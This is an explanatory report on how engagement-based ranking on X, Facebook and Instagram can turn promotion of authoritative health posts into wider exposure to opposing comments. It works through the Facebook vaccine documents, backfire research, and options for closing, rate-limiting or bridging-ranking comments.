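# Why boosting authoritative content in ranked feeds can amplify what it opposes

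## How ranked feeds promote sources, and what counts as a backfire

A ranked feed is a stream of posts that a platform orders by a score calculated for each user, instead of by time. Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok all run ranked feeds. These platforms also try to weaken claims they consider false or harmful by attaching fact-checks, putting warnings over posts, and giving more room to authoritative content. Authoritative content comes from sources the platform treats as reliable, such as health agencies and established news outlets, though these sources can be wrong. An authority boost is any change that makes authoritative content more visible. Counter-content means the claims that a boost or a warning is meant to weaken, whether they appear in posts, comments, quote posts or on other sites.

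Content that opposes authoritative sources sometimes seems to get more attention after a platform boosts those sources. Whether it did, and whether the boost caused the increase, depends on how the feed works and on what one chooses to count.

### From candidate posts to a score

When a user opens the app, the platform first collects candidates, the posts that could appear. According to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the code that X released in 2023 collects roughly 1,500 candidates per request, about half of them from accounts the user follows. A lightweight model then narrows down the candidates. On Facebook, this step leaves about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

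A heavier model predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. The code that X (2026) released for its "For You" feed lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. Meta says in its public description of Facebook's feed that it uses more than 100 prediction models, including one for how likely the user is to comment and another for how likely they are to spend time reading other people's comments.

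The platform then folds the predictions into one number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram, and X uses the same form:

S(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(c)

Here c is a candidate post and S(c) is its score for a given user. The index j runs over actions such as liking, commenting and reposting. The term pⱼ(c) is the model's prediction for action j on post c, usually a probability but sometimes an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing. The platform sets the weight wⱼ, which determines how much a unit of that action counts toward the score. The score is the sum (Σ) of each prediction multiplied by its weight. On X, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that people are likely to report loses points. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

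In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 4 and a report −20. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 0.1% chance of reporting it, so A scores 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. For post B the chances are 4%, 4% and 0.2%, so B scores 0.04 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.16. B ranks above A, although the user is less likely to like B and twice as likely to report it. Because the terms are added, as Li and Gao point out, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. Here, one comment adds as much to the score as four likes, whatever the comment says.

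Ordering posts this way is called engagement-based ranking, where engagement means any action a user takes on an item, including time spent looking at it. Platforms do it because it keeps people coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review written jointly by platform staff and academics, cites a long-running Twitter test in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

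Real systems are more complicated than the formula. Instagram multiplies some groups of terms as well as adding them, and it tunes its weights with live tests against a few company-wide metrics. The predictions also reflect a good deal of personal habit. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's like prediction and the viewer's past rate of liking, and 0.46 for comments. So someone who comments a lot will tend to get high comment predictions across posts, and the comment term will count for more in their feed than in the feed of someone who never comments.

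Platforms also add ranking terms that don't depend on the viewer. YouTube predicts whether a video is "authoritative content" and uses that prediction in ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Two of that review's co-authors discussed the balance between engagement and other signals in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, thought nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Meta for four and a half years, said engagement terms nonetheless remain dominant.

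### Where a platform can intervene

The most direct method is to add something to the score. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a large Chinese short-video platform that did this with videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the score of such a video became

Score = f(user, video, context) + b

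where f is the ordinary score and b is a positive constant. The boost guaranteed nothing. A reminder reached the feed only if b lifted it past some other video that would otherwise have made the cut, and once a user had received one reminder the platform switched the boost off for that user. Subtraction works the same way in reverse: Facebook pushes down posts with sensational health claims.

A platform can also promote a source by bypassing the ranking score. Facebook first ranks posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, then inserts recommended posts among them. X's code includes a module that injects ads and sets their positions, which amounts to reserving slots. A panel of news or health information pinned to the top of a feed works the same way. Facebook adds ads in the last step, after all the scoring, so a health ministry can reach people whose predicted interest in it is close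 to zero, either by buying the space or by getting it free from the platform.

Other interventions act on the post itself and may not change its position in the feed. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) gives several examples. TikTok labeled posts about COVID-19 vaccines with banners that linked to authoritative information. A label is a notice on a post that stays visible and shareable. Facebook and Instagram often cover a post that fact-checkers have debunked with a warning screen, which users have to click through to see the post. In 2020, Twitter (now X) blocked likes and plain retweets on some misleading election posts, but users could still share them by adding a comment.

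Labels and covers can still affect a post's score indirectly, however. Meta's list of signals behind Facebook's predictions includes whether fact-checkers have rated a post false, the number of comments on it, and the ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views. A "false" rating can therefore lower a post's score while the argument it provokes raises the score. The net effect has to be measured, and it may differ between platforms.

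### Exposure, engagement, belief and production

Suppose a platform boosts a health agency's post saying that a vaccine is safe, and somebody objects that the boost "amplified" the claim that the vaccine is dangerous. "Amplified" could mean that people saw the claim more often (exposure), that they liked, replied to or shared it more often (engagement), that more people came to believe it (belief), or that opponents wrote more posts and comments making it (production).

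These can change independently, even in opposite directions. Three hundred new hostile comments that nobody scrolls down to add a lot of production but almost no exposure, while an old video that the ranker starts showing to another million people adds exposure without new production. Engagement is especially hard to interpret because a click is, in Stray's words, "an ambiguous signal". If a post draws 200 comments before it gets a "false" label and 300 after, the extra hundred may come from believers defending it, or equally from readers criticising the author and pasting in the fact-check. Neither a comment count nor the formula above can distinguish the two groups. If the ranker counts the criticism as interest, it shows the post to more people, so those who reject the claim end up increasing exposure to it.

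Reposts have the same problem. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (Seki, Murata and colleagues, 2026) studied 478,089 reposts on Japanese X in 2024 about vaccine "shedding", the unsupported claim that vaccinated people give off harmful substances. Reposting of the claim fell sharply after news outlets carried a denial by three medical societies, so the study found no "diffusion-level backfire", its term for a rise in such reposting. Yet of 43,034 users followed from the weeks before to the weeks after, only 77 went from mostly reposting the claim to mostly reposting its critics. Some 15,000 of the claim's supporters stopped reposting on the subject. Engagement therefore changed a lot with hardly any visible conversion, and even the engagement is uncertain evidence, since the paper notes that some people repost a thing to attack it.

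A backfire can affect what people see or what they believe. An exposure backfire occurs when an intervention causes people to see more content opposing authoritative sources than they otherwise would. A belief backfire occurs when a correction makes people believe the corrected claim more strongly.

### The rise and retreat of belief backfire

Belief backfire is the more famous of the two, mostly because of an experiment that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. *Nudges in a post-truth world*, a later article, describes the design. Participants read mock news stories with a genuine quotation from President George W. Bush implying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Some versions added a correction from the Duelfer Report, an official inquiry that found neither stockpiles nor a weapons programme.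 Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Hussein had had the weapons than conservatives who had not read it.

Nyhan and Reifler saw the backfire effect in 2005, but when they tried again in 2006, the correction moved conservatives towards the facts, according to *Processing political misinformation*. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported their early results. The pair had tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found one backfire, again about Iraqi weapons, which did not appear when they phrased the correction more simply. In the fuller paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) described five experiments on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They reported no correction capable of triggering the effect, although they had picked polarised issues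 where one would expect it.

Poor measurement may account for some of the earlier findings of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a repeat of a 2017 experiment in which debunking vaccine myths had appeared to backfire. The new experiment used several questions to measure each belief, because answers to a single question are noisy and researchers had already linked single-question measures to apparent backfires. The effect did not replicate. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, wrote that later research and media coverage had exaggerated how general his earlier finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

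The literature survey in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that corrections tend to reduce the influence of a false claim without eliminating it. The study itself also found that some participants became more committed to their position on a policy after a chatbot argued with them from values they did not share. This differs from the effect Nyhan and Reifler reported because it involved no factual correction, but it is a reason to call belief backfire rare rather than impossible.

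The belief experiments don't settle whether exposure backfire happens. Researchers showed the correction to every participant assigned to read it and then asked what they thought, so no ranking system influenced who saw it. In a ranked feed, a correction could persuade nine readers in ten, and the argument in the replies could still spread the original claim to many people who would not otherwise have seen it.

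### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing labelled posts with unlabelled ones is an unreliable test for an exposure backfire because platforms do not label at random. Fact-checkers have limited time and spend it on posts that are already spreading, so labelled posts would have had more views even without the label, a difference known as a selection effect.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts that make false claims, 100 would get 50,000 views each without labels, and the other 900 would get 1,000 each. The platform labels 80 of the 100 most-viewed posts, and each label cuts a post's views by a fifth.

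| Group | Posts | Views each if left alone | Views each in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-spreading, labelled | 80 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Fast-spreading, unlabelled | 20 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Slow, unlabelled | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, every label reduced its post's audience, yet the labelled posts average 40,000 views and the 920 unlabelled ones about 2,065. Comparing those averages would wrongly suggest that a label multiplies a post's audience by nineteen. Comparing fast posts only with other fast posts gives the right answer, but with real posts nobody knows for certain which ones would have taken off.

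Tracking one post over time does not solve the problem. Suppose a post gets 2,000 views on Monday. Fact-checkers notice it because its views are climbing, and the platform labels it early on Tuesday. By Tuesday night it has had another 10,000 views, but it would have had 12,500 without the label. A before-and-after comparison shows a fivefold rise in daily views, even though the label reduced Tuesday's views.

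The bias can also make an intervention look more effective than it was, when the platform or the press steps in near the peak of interest. In the Japanese shedding data, 19,081 users reposted posts supporting the claim in the twenty days before the news coverage of the denial, and 6,642 did in the twenty days after. But the earlier period began with the launch of Japan's routine COVID-19 vaccinations on October 1, which had set off a burst of posting, and such bursts die down on their own. Seki and colleagues respond that reposting of the claim also fell well below its level before October, and that the critics' side lost far fewer reposters than the claim's side did. Both points have some force, but the number of people reposting the critics had already jumped from 4,810 to 20,765 when the vaccinations began, so the later coverage of the denial cannot have caused that shift. The study shows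 that reposting of the claim did not surge, but it cannot show how much of the fall the denial caused because it had no comparable group of users who missed the news.

Selection also happens inside the ranker. When a feed scores posts on both quality and predicted engagement, a low-quality post gets in only if its predicted engagement is high. Among the posts people see, low quality will then be correlated with high engagement, even if the two are unrelated in the whole pool. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring a relationship from the posts shown, though the platform staff at their workshop believed from other evidence that quality and engagement are often negatively related.

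Random assignment deals with most of this. In the sleep-reminder experiment, chance decided which users got the boosted scores, so existing differences between users or videos can't explain the results. Luo and colleagues found that the boost raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost. They think the ranker had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned this from their reactions to the reminders. This explanation is less secure than the increase itself, because it relies on patterns in the platform's logs rather than on the randomisation. The experiment measured time spent in the app, not exposure to opposing claims. It does show, which matters for authority boosts, that a temporary boost can change what the ranker shows long after the boost ends.

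Even a good experiment of this type misses a boost's effects on what people post. If the boost provokes opponents into writing more, their posts go out to users in both groups, so comparing the groups will not reveal the increase. Cunningham and colleagues note the same limit in the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who make the posts.

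## Opposing comments under promoted posts

Suppose a platform promotes a vaccine post from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to people who don't follow UNICEF. More people who distrust vaccines will see the post, and some of them will comment. The platform may then show their comments to later viewers along with the post. Promoting the post can therefore also spread rebuttals of it, sometimes to people who would never otherwise have seen them.

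### Who comments when a post travels further

In 2021 a UNICEF staff member described this pattern to Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Horwitz and Glazer for *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg's Bid to Get America Vaccinated*, an article based on leaked company documents. The agency's pro-vaccine posts met "a huge deluge of antivax sentiment" when they reached a wider audience than usual, for instance because they featured a famous person.

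A post can draw anti-vaccination comments without arguing for vaccination. *User-Driven Comments on a Facebook Advertisement Recruiting Canadian Parents in a Study* (Tustin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2018) analysed a vaccine debate that broke out under a paid ad that was only looking for research participants. In *Using YouTube to Disseminate Effective Vaccination Pain Treatment for Babies*, researchers report that 40% of the comments on their video about easing babies' pain during injections were anti-vaccination.

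Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, measured how comments change with the audience. They paid Facebook to show posts on racial justice, made with the campaign group Color of Change, to about 135,000 people in Democratic, evenly split and Republican areas. People in Republican areas used "like" and other reactions less often than people in Democratic areas but commented more, with about 13 comments per 1,000 people reached, compared with 8 in Democratic areas. About 55% of comments in Democratic areas and 75% in Republican areas leaned conservative. Conservative comments therefore rose from roughly 4.4 per 1,000 people reached in Democratic areas to 9.8 in Republican areas, while supportive comments stayed near 3 in both.

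These areas differ in more than politics, and Facebook delivered the ads to the people it predicted were most likely to react, comment or share. Still, most comments leaned conservative even where Republicans had won less than 30% of the vote. A promoted post can evidently attract a hostile comment section even in politically sympathetic areas.

On Twitter, opponents of vaccines mostly replied to large accounts. In *Characterizing the Anti-Vaxxers' Reply Behavior on Social Media*, Miyazaki and Tanaka (2021) collected 8.6 million English tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February to December 2020 and grouped some 47,000 active users by whom they retweeted. Replies made up 5.1% of the anti-vaccine group's tweets, 3.0% of the pro-vaccine group's and 1.3% of the neutral group's. About a third of the anti-vaccine replies went to people outside the group. Neutral accounts received 18.7% of the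 anti-vaccine replies, and pro-vaccine accounts received only 4.7%. Pro-vaccine users sent 86% of their replies to each other.

The accounts that received anti-vaccine replies had a median of 194,652 followers in the paper's table, against 1,141 for those that received none, though the text gives a much smaller gap, a factor of 19. These accounts' profiles more often contained words such as "health", "professor", "governor" and "news". Tweets with more retweets also drew more anti-vaccine replies, as one would expect if a boost attracts opponents. But widely shared tweets presumably get more replies of every kind, and nobody randomized how widely the tweets were shared.

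### The Facebook vaccine documents

In March 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the World Health Organization (WHO) as many free ads as it needed and offered other authoritative organisations millions in ad credits. A year later he announced that Facebook would help bring 50 million people to COVID-19 vaccines. By then his staff were warning each other about opposing comments under promoted posts. Their memos became public after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress.

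The best-known passage, about free ads, comes from a March 2021 report that O'Sullivan, Duffy and colleagues quote in *Facebook is having a tougher time managing vaccine misinformation*. An employee wrote that UNICEF and the WHO "will not use free ad spend" because they didn't want to encourage the anti-vaccine commenters who "swarm their Pages". WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press story, says without qualification that the agencies refused the advertising. But in a longer extract published by the technology site Gizmodo, the sentence begins "We've heard that", so the employee was passing on a second-hand account. UNICEF told the Journal that it had kept using the credits because its surveys showed the campaigns were raising confidence in vaccines. The WHO did not respond to O'Sullivan and colleagues. Both agencies evidently complained about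 the comments, but the claim that both turned down the ads is doubtful.

The complaints had a factual basis. Two memos included a screenshot of a UNICEF post offering expert answers to common questions about the vaccines. A comment under the post saying that posts like this made the commenter "very wary" had 795 reactions.

Facebook had little ability to find anti-vaccine comments. Its systems for detecting vaccine posts to remove or demote did not work on comments, so in late February 2021 two data scientists improvised a scan. They concluded that vaccine hesitancy was twice as common in comments as in posts, and that the company's ability to detect it was "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". In another internal test, summarised by Gizmodo, Facebook's software was 20% more likely to flag pro-vaccine comments on a sample post as "problematic" than anti-vaccine ones. If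 Facebook had demoted comments based on those flags, it would have demoted pro-vaccine comments at a higher rate. Fact-checkers' warning labels did not apply to comments either, as Chan, Beaman and Zhang (2021) noted in *Vaccine misinformation in Facebook comment sections*.

One employee proposed the blunter solution of removing all comments under vaccine posts until detection improved. A colleague wrote on March 2 that they were "very interested", but Facebook did not adopt the idea. Imran Ahmed, a critic of Facebook who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Associated Press that the company kept the comments because engagement brings in advertising money, though this is his inference about its motive. Facebook said it had needed time to consider and implement changes.

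A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that the research was preliminary and "over-states the amount of misleading vaccine content", and that vaccine hesitancy among US users had fallen by about half since January. Facebook had also written in *Moving Past the Finger Pointing* in July 2021 that more than 2 billion people had viewed authoritative information about COVID-19 and vaccines on its platform. Neither figure shows much about the effect of the comments. Hesitancy fell during a national vaccination campaign, and it might have fallen further without the comments. The 2 billion figure counts people who saw the authoritative information, regardless of the comments underneath it.

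### What the percentages and the 775 million count

Press reports give several figures for the share of hostile comments. The Verge's *Eight things we learned from the Facebook Papers* includes one from an employee's remark on a March 2021 memo.

| Estimate | What Facebook staff counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Comments on English vaccine posts that risked discouraging vaccination (initial testing) | The Journal |
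| 50% | Comments on English vaccine posts that expressed vaccine hesitancy | The Verge |
| Over 50% | Hesitant comments among those that users viewed on vaccine content | Gizmodo |
| Up to 60% | Comments on vaccine posts that were anti-vaccine or reluctant | WHYY |
| About 67% | Anti-vaccine comments among 110 English comments that mentioned COVID-19 and vaccines | The Journal, Gizmodo |

The estimates differ partly because staff used different definitions. A parent who writes that she will wait a few months is reluctant, but a strict coder might not count her comment as discouraging others. Staff also counted different things: comments people wrote, comments people viewed, or comments from anywhere on Facebook, including under posts that weren't about vaccines. The sample of 110 is also small, so even if the employee drew it at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points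 either way.

None of these figures covers only the comments under health agencies' posts. According to another memo, more than a fifth of English vaccine posts were hostile to vaccination, and a comment supporting such a post would also count as hostile. So the share of hostile comments under a promoted UNICEF post could be higher or lower than 41%.

The memo with the 41% figure also put views of comments on vaccine-related posts at 775 million a day. That number covers all comments on those posts, including friendly ones, as TheWrap correctly reported. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Knew Anti-Vax Comments on Pages Pushing COVID Jabs Were 'Huge Problem'* wrongly attributed all of those views to anti-vaccine comments. If hostile comments got a proportional 41% of the views, they had about 318 million a day. The figures count views, not people, so someone who reads ten comments adds ten.

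The documents show that hostile comments were common and that staff worried about them, but they include no measurement of boosting's effect. To measure it, Facebook would have had to compare comments on promoted posts with comments on similar posts it had not promoted, and the reported memos describe no such comparison. Even the company's ranking test on about 6,000 users varied which vaccine posts people saw, not how widely a given post was shown.

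Later research outside the company found similar shares of opposing comments. Tizzani and Mejova (2026), in *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, followed 7,213 YouTube videos that mentioned vaccination between November 2024 and May 2025, and used a language model to classify comments on those with at least ten. Under strongly pro-vaccine videos, 35.9% of comments disagreed with the video and 24.4% agreed. Under strongly anti-vaccine videos, 18.6% disagreed. When health channels posted the strongly pro-vaccine videos, 47.4% of comments disagreed, though this figure comes from only 291 comments.

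In the same data, the median strongly pro-vaccine video had 135 views, and 52% of these videos had no comments. Hostile comments can only be a problem on videos that people watch, and a boost can bring viewers to an obscure one.

A wide definition of opposition can make the share of opposing comments much higher. In *Exploring Vaccine Hesitancy in the Philippines*, Silvallana, Elias and Catalan-Matamoros (2025) classed 593 of 741 comments (80%) as hesitant under two television news videos that announced the country's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, but only 46 of the 593 refused the vaccine outright. The share also depends on the vaccine. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination and Social Media* reports a trial with mothers of teenage girls in which 54 of 123 comments (44%) on posts about the HPV vaccine were unfavourable, compared with 14 of 67 (21%) on posts about other vaccines.

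### What opposing comments do to readers

Donati and Song tested this in the second stage of their study, with about a million Facebook users who had not seen the earlier ads. Everyone received the same racial justice posts. The researchers randomly varied whether a post came with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. The comments came from real users in the first stage. Software hid new comments as they arrived, so participants could not influence one another.

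Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. The increases came mainly from Republican areas. Donati and Song bought reach instead of engagement and showed each ad to a user only once. This made the comparison cleaner, but it means the experiment can't show whether Facebook's ranker would have spread the posts further in response.

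In a companion survey experiment, people who saw the opposing comments spent longer on the posts, thought less of the organisation and gave it 7.2% less money. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in this. An organisation that looked only at its Facebook statistics would have thought the hostile comments were helping.

The fall in donations took little argument. In the first stage, fewer than one in five comments on the average post gave a reason for the position they expressed. Donati and Song think opposing comments surprise readers by contrasting with the post, and so draw attention away from it. Facebook's researchers worried more that such comments could make a minority view look like the majority's. The employee who found that two-thirds of the 110 comments he checked were anti-vaccine compared this with a poll in which such views were 40 points less common, and a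 February 2021 report warned that the mismatch could make vaccine hesitancy look normal. The fall in donations is compatible with either explanation.

Evidence on factual claims is thinner. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites earlier work in which comments disputing a true post led readers to distrust the facts in it. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (2025), Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer tested critical comments under a post that rejected science. They randomly assigned 470 adults to watch either an unrelated video or one in which an influencer rejected medical science, shown with factual, insulting, mixed or no critical comments. None of the comments changed the video's effect on trust in scientists or attitudes to research. But the participants mostly liked science already and the video barely changed their views, so the comments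 had little to undo. The study is therefore weak evidence against an effect on undecided people.

### Counting the net exposure

A boost adds comments to what people see, but it also pushes something else out of the feed. Let N be the number of impressions the boost adds, k the average number of comments a user sees per impression, and q the share of those comments that oppose the post. Let d be the average amount of counter-content in the item that the boosted post displaces, including the comments under that item. Then

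Net change in counter-content views = N(k·q − d)

In this example, N = 1,000,000, k = 0.9 and d = 0.05 are invented, and q = 0.41 comes from the Facebook memo. Each added impression brings 0.9 × 0.41 = 0.369 views of opposing comments and removes 0.05 views of counter-content elsewhere, for a net gain of 0.319. The boost therefore adds 319,000 views of counter-content, which would be an exposure backfire by the definition in the previous section.

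The sign changes when k·q equals d. With the values of q and d above, this happens at k = 0.12, or about one comment seen for every eight impressions.

For ads, k can be far below this. Comments on Facebook ads stay hidden until the user clicks, and Donati and Song found that only about 0.25% of users expanded a post without comments and about 0.30% expanded one with comments. If users see two comments per expanded post, k ≈ 0.006. With the other inputs unchanged, the boost reduces counter-content views by about 48,000. If ads worked the same way in 2021, the free advertising at the centre of the Facebook case is unlikely to have shown hostile comments to many viewers, although commenters could still have filled the agencies' pages.

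What the boost displaces matters just as much. In the first calculation it mostly displaces holiday photos and recipes, but it could replace other vaccine posts instead. According to Gizmodo, Facebook staff estimated that between 25% and 50% of the vaccine content users saw was hesitant. If we use the lower figure and assume that the replaced posts had the same comments as the agency's post, then d = 0.25 + 0.369 = 0.619, and the boost removes 250,000 views.

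| Case | k | q | d | Net change per million impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost replaces mostly unrelated posts | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.05 | +319,000 |
| Comments hidden behind a click | 0.006 | 0.41 | 0.05 | −48,000 |
| Boost replaces other vaccine posts | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.619 | −250,000 |
| Comments closed | 0 | – | 0.05 | −50,000 |

The formula leaves out people who would have seen the post anyway. If the boost attracts opponents, these people also see a more hostile comment section. If they account for M impressions and the opposing share would have been q₀ without the boost, the extra views are M·k·(q − q₀). With the invented values M = 500,000 and q₀ = 0.20, that adds 94,500 views to the first case.

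The formula also treats a hostile comment under a vaccine post the same as a standalone hostile post, although only the comment appears alongside the agency's message. A vaccine post can expose more people to hostile comments and also persuade more people, which is roughly what UNICEF said its surveys showed.

### Closing, moderating and re-ranking comments

Closing comments sets k to zero. In late March 2021, Facebook began letting users turn off comments on their public posts. Opponents can still attack the post elsewhere. The organisation also loses some attention, since engagement with posts in Donati and Song's study was 13% higher with comments than without them.

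The more serious objection is that closing comments silences fair criticism of authorities, who are sometimes wrong. Silvallana and colleagues trace part of the distrust in the Philippine comments they studied to Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine that the government gave to schoolchildren before its manufacturer announced that it could increase risk. Someone who brought that up in 2021 was citing a real event. Criticism can also improve the message. *Design and evaluation of a co-produced social media campaign* describes an effort to stop risky behaviour around water in Queensland's national parks, where 13 of 55 Instagram comments objected to the post or its tone, which some found condescending. The organisers would have missed this feedback if comments had been closed.

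Facebook staff saw the same difficulty with removing comments and posts one by one. In a memo that Gizmodo lists, an employee called it "normal to express uncertainty or doubt" and concluded that removing individual comments or posts for doing so was not defensible.

Moderation could in principle hide false claims and leave fair questions alone, but that requires telling them apart. Filters for abusive language won't separate them. When Miyazaki and Tanaka scored replies between groups for toxicity, fewer than 3% from any group passed the threshold for highly hostile language. A better approach is to have a language model judge each comment against the post it answers. GPT-4o mini, the small model that Tizzani and Mejova used, matched human labels on 73 of 100 comments and mistook agreement for disagreement, or the reverse, on ten. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but detecting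 disagreement doesn't establish that a comment is false.

Some measures avoid judging individual comments. In April 2021 Facebook cut the number of comments one person could make on posts from authoritative health sources from 300 an hour to 13, because its research had traced much of the anti-vaccine content to a small number of people. This limit seems hard to object to, since few people with a sincere question need to ask it more than 13 times in an hour. UNICEF told Facebook that it pinned helpful comments to the top on Instagram, usually starting with a link to vaccine information. Facebook also offered commenters ready-made vaccine facts to add to their comments. Users saw comments containing these facts more than 10 million times in August 2021, a tiny number compared with 775 million comment views a day.

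A platform can also reorder comments without removing any. Ranking them by likes gives unpredictable results. Hesitant comments drew more likes and replies in the Philippine study, but pro-vaccine comments got more likes in a 2016 study of 1,489 Facebook comments, described in the review *Analysis of the Anti-Vaccine Movement in Social Networks*. Miyazaki and Tanaka suggest ranking anti-vaccine users' replies lower under prominent accounts' posts, but this would push down even a reasonable question because of who asked it.

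Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, propose bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. They consider a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B tends to reject. A reply that only A likes probably repeats the claim, and one that only B likes won't persuade anybody in A. A reply that both groups like has a good chance of being accurate and persuasive. X's Community Notes already selects notes this way, using users' past ratings to work out who usually disagrees with whom.

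A simplified version multiplies the approval rates of the two groups. For example, 90% of vaccine sceptics and 10% of supporters might approve of a comment calling the vaccine poison, while 60% of sceptics and 55% of supporters approve of one asking how often a side effect occurs. The products are 0.09 and 0.33, so the question ranks first. If sceptics made up more than 60% of those voting, ranking by likes would put the poison comment first. A comment that only thanks the agency would also rank low if sceptics disliked it, so the method doesn't simply favour the authority's side.

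Its weakness is that it works slowly. Peng and Grimmelmann acknowledge that Community Notes does less to curb the early spread of misinformation, possibly because it requires too many votes. The delay matters less for a typical pro-vaccine video, which takes a median of 32 days to collect 90% of its views in Tizzani and Mejova's data. But a boost can deliver a million impressions in an afternoon, before enough people from both groups have voted. Peng and Grimmelmann also acknowledge that organised users may be able to game Community Notes.

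Bridging would also deliberately leave some opposing comments near the top. In the first worked case, the boost would stop adding to counter-content only if opposing comments fell below 5.6% of the comments people see. A ranking that lets fair criticism through will probably not get the share that low, and would improve the objections people read more than it would reduce their number.

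## How engagement scores count hostile replies as a reason to show more

Opposing comments can also lead a ranked feed to show a post to more people. Platforms treat a comment, or a reply on X, as a sign that users want to see the post. X's scoring formula uses a single prediction of how likely a user is to reply, whatever the reply says, so a reply thanking the author adds as much to the score as one calling the author a liar.

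### X's reply weight in 2023 and 2026

X published part of its ranking code in March 2023. According to Li and Gao, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, which made a reply worth 27 likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code, gives the same weights for replies and likes. An early summary, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that X replaced the first weights it had published, which may explain the difference.

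According to the NYU summary, a reply that the post's author responded to also counted as much as 75 reposts. A health agency could therefore gain a lot of reach by answering its critics. A predicted 0.1% chance that a user would reply and get an answer would add 0.075 to the score, as much as a 15% chance of a like.

Reports lowered a post's score. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* puts the 2023 weight of a report at about −369, so one report cancelled about 27 replies.

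X released code again in January, May and August 2026, and each version still used a weighted sum. The August release included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces them, and its figure of 5.0 for a reply matches Li and Gao's.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
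| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

One user report against a post now cancels the score from about 47 replies. Foreground Digital also lists weights of −58.8 for muting the author, −43.2 for marking a post "not interested" and −31.2 for blocking the author.

The platform multiplies each action's weight by the predicted probability of that action, so an action with a large weight may still add little to the score if it is unlikely. The weights reflect how often an action happens as well as how much X values it, according to a comment in X's code noted by Foreground Digital. We can roughly estimate what replies contribute from Li and Gao's collection of 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, in which the average post had 39.35 likes, 8.31 reposts and 3.81 replies. If we multiply these counts by the weights, replies supply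 65% of the points from the three actions at the old reply weight and 41% at the new one. Real predictions vary by viewer, but replies still appear to contribute substantially to the score.

### What the weights do to a disputed post

In an invented example, post A is popular and uncontroversial, while post B starts arguments. The model predicts the following for one user:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score at reply weight 13.5 | Score at reply weight 5.0 |
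|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| B | 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.065 |

With the 2023 weights, B's score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.005 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.150. That is 2.4 times A's score, although the user is less than half as likely to like B. With the 2026 reply weight, B still ranks first, at 1.4 times A's score. A would rank first only if the reply weight fell below 2.5.

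Negative feedback can change the order much more easily. At the August 2026 weights, B leads by 0.020, and it would lose that lead if the user's chance of reporting it were about 1 in 11,700 higher than their chance of reporting A. For muting, a difference of about 1 in 2,900 would be enough. But the negative feedback terms help only if hostile users mute and report. Someone who likes arguing with health agencies has no reason to mute them, so the model will predict a high chance of a reply and a low chance of negative feedback.

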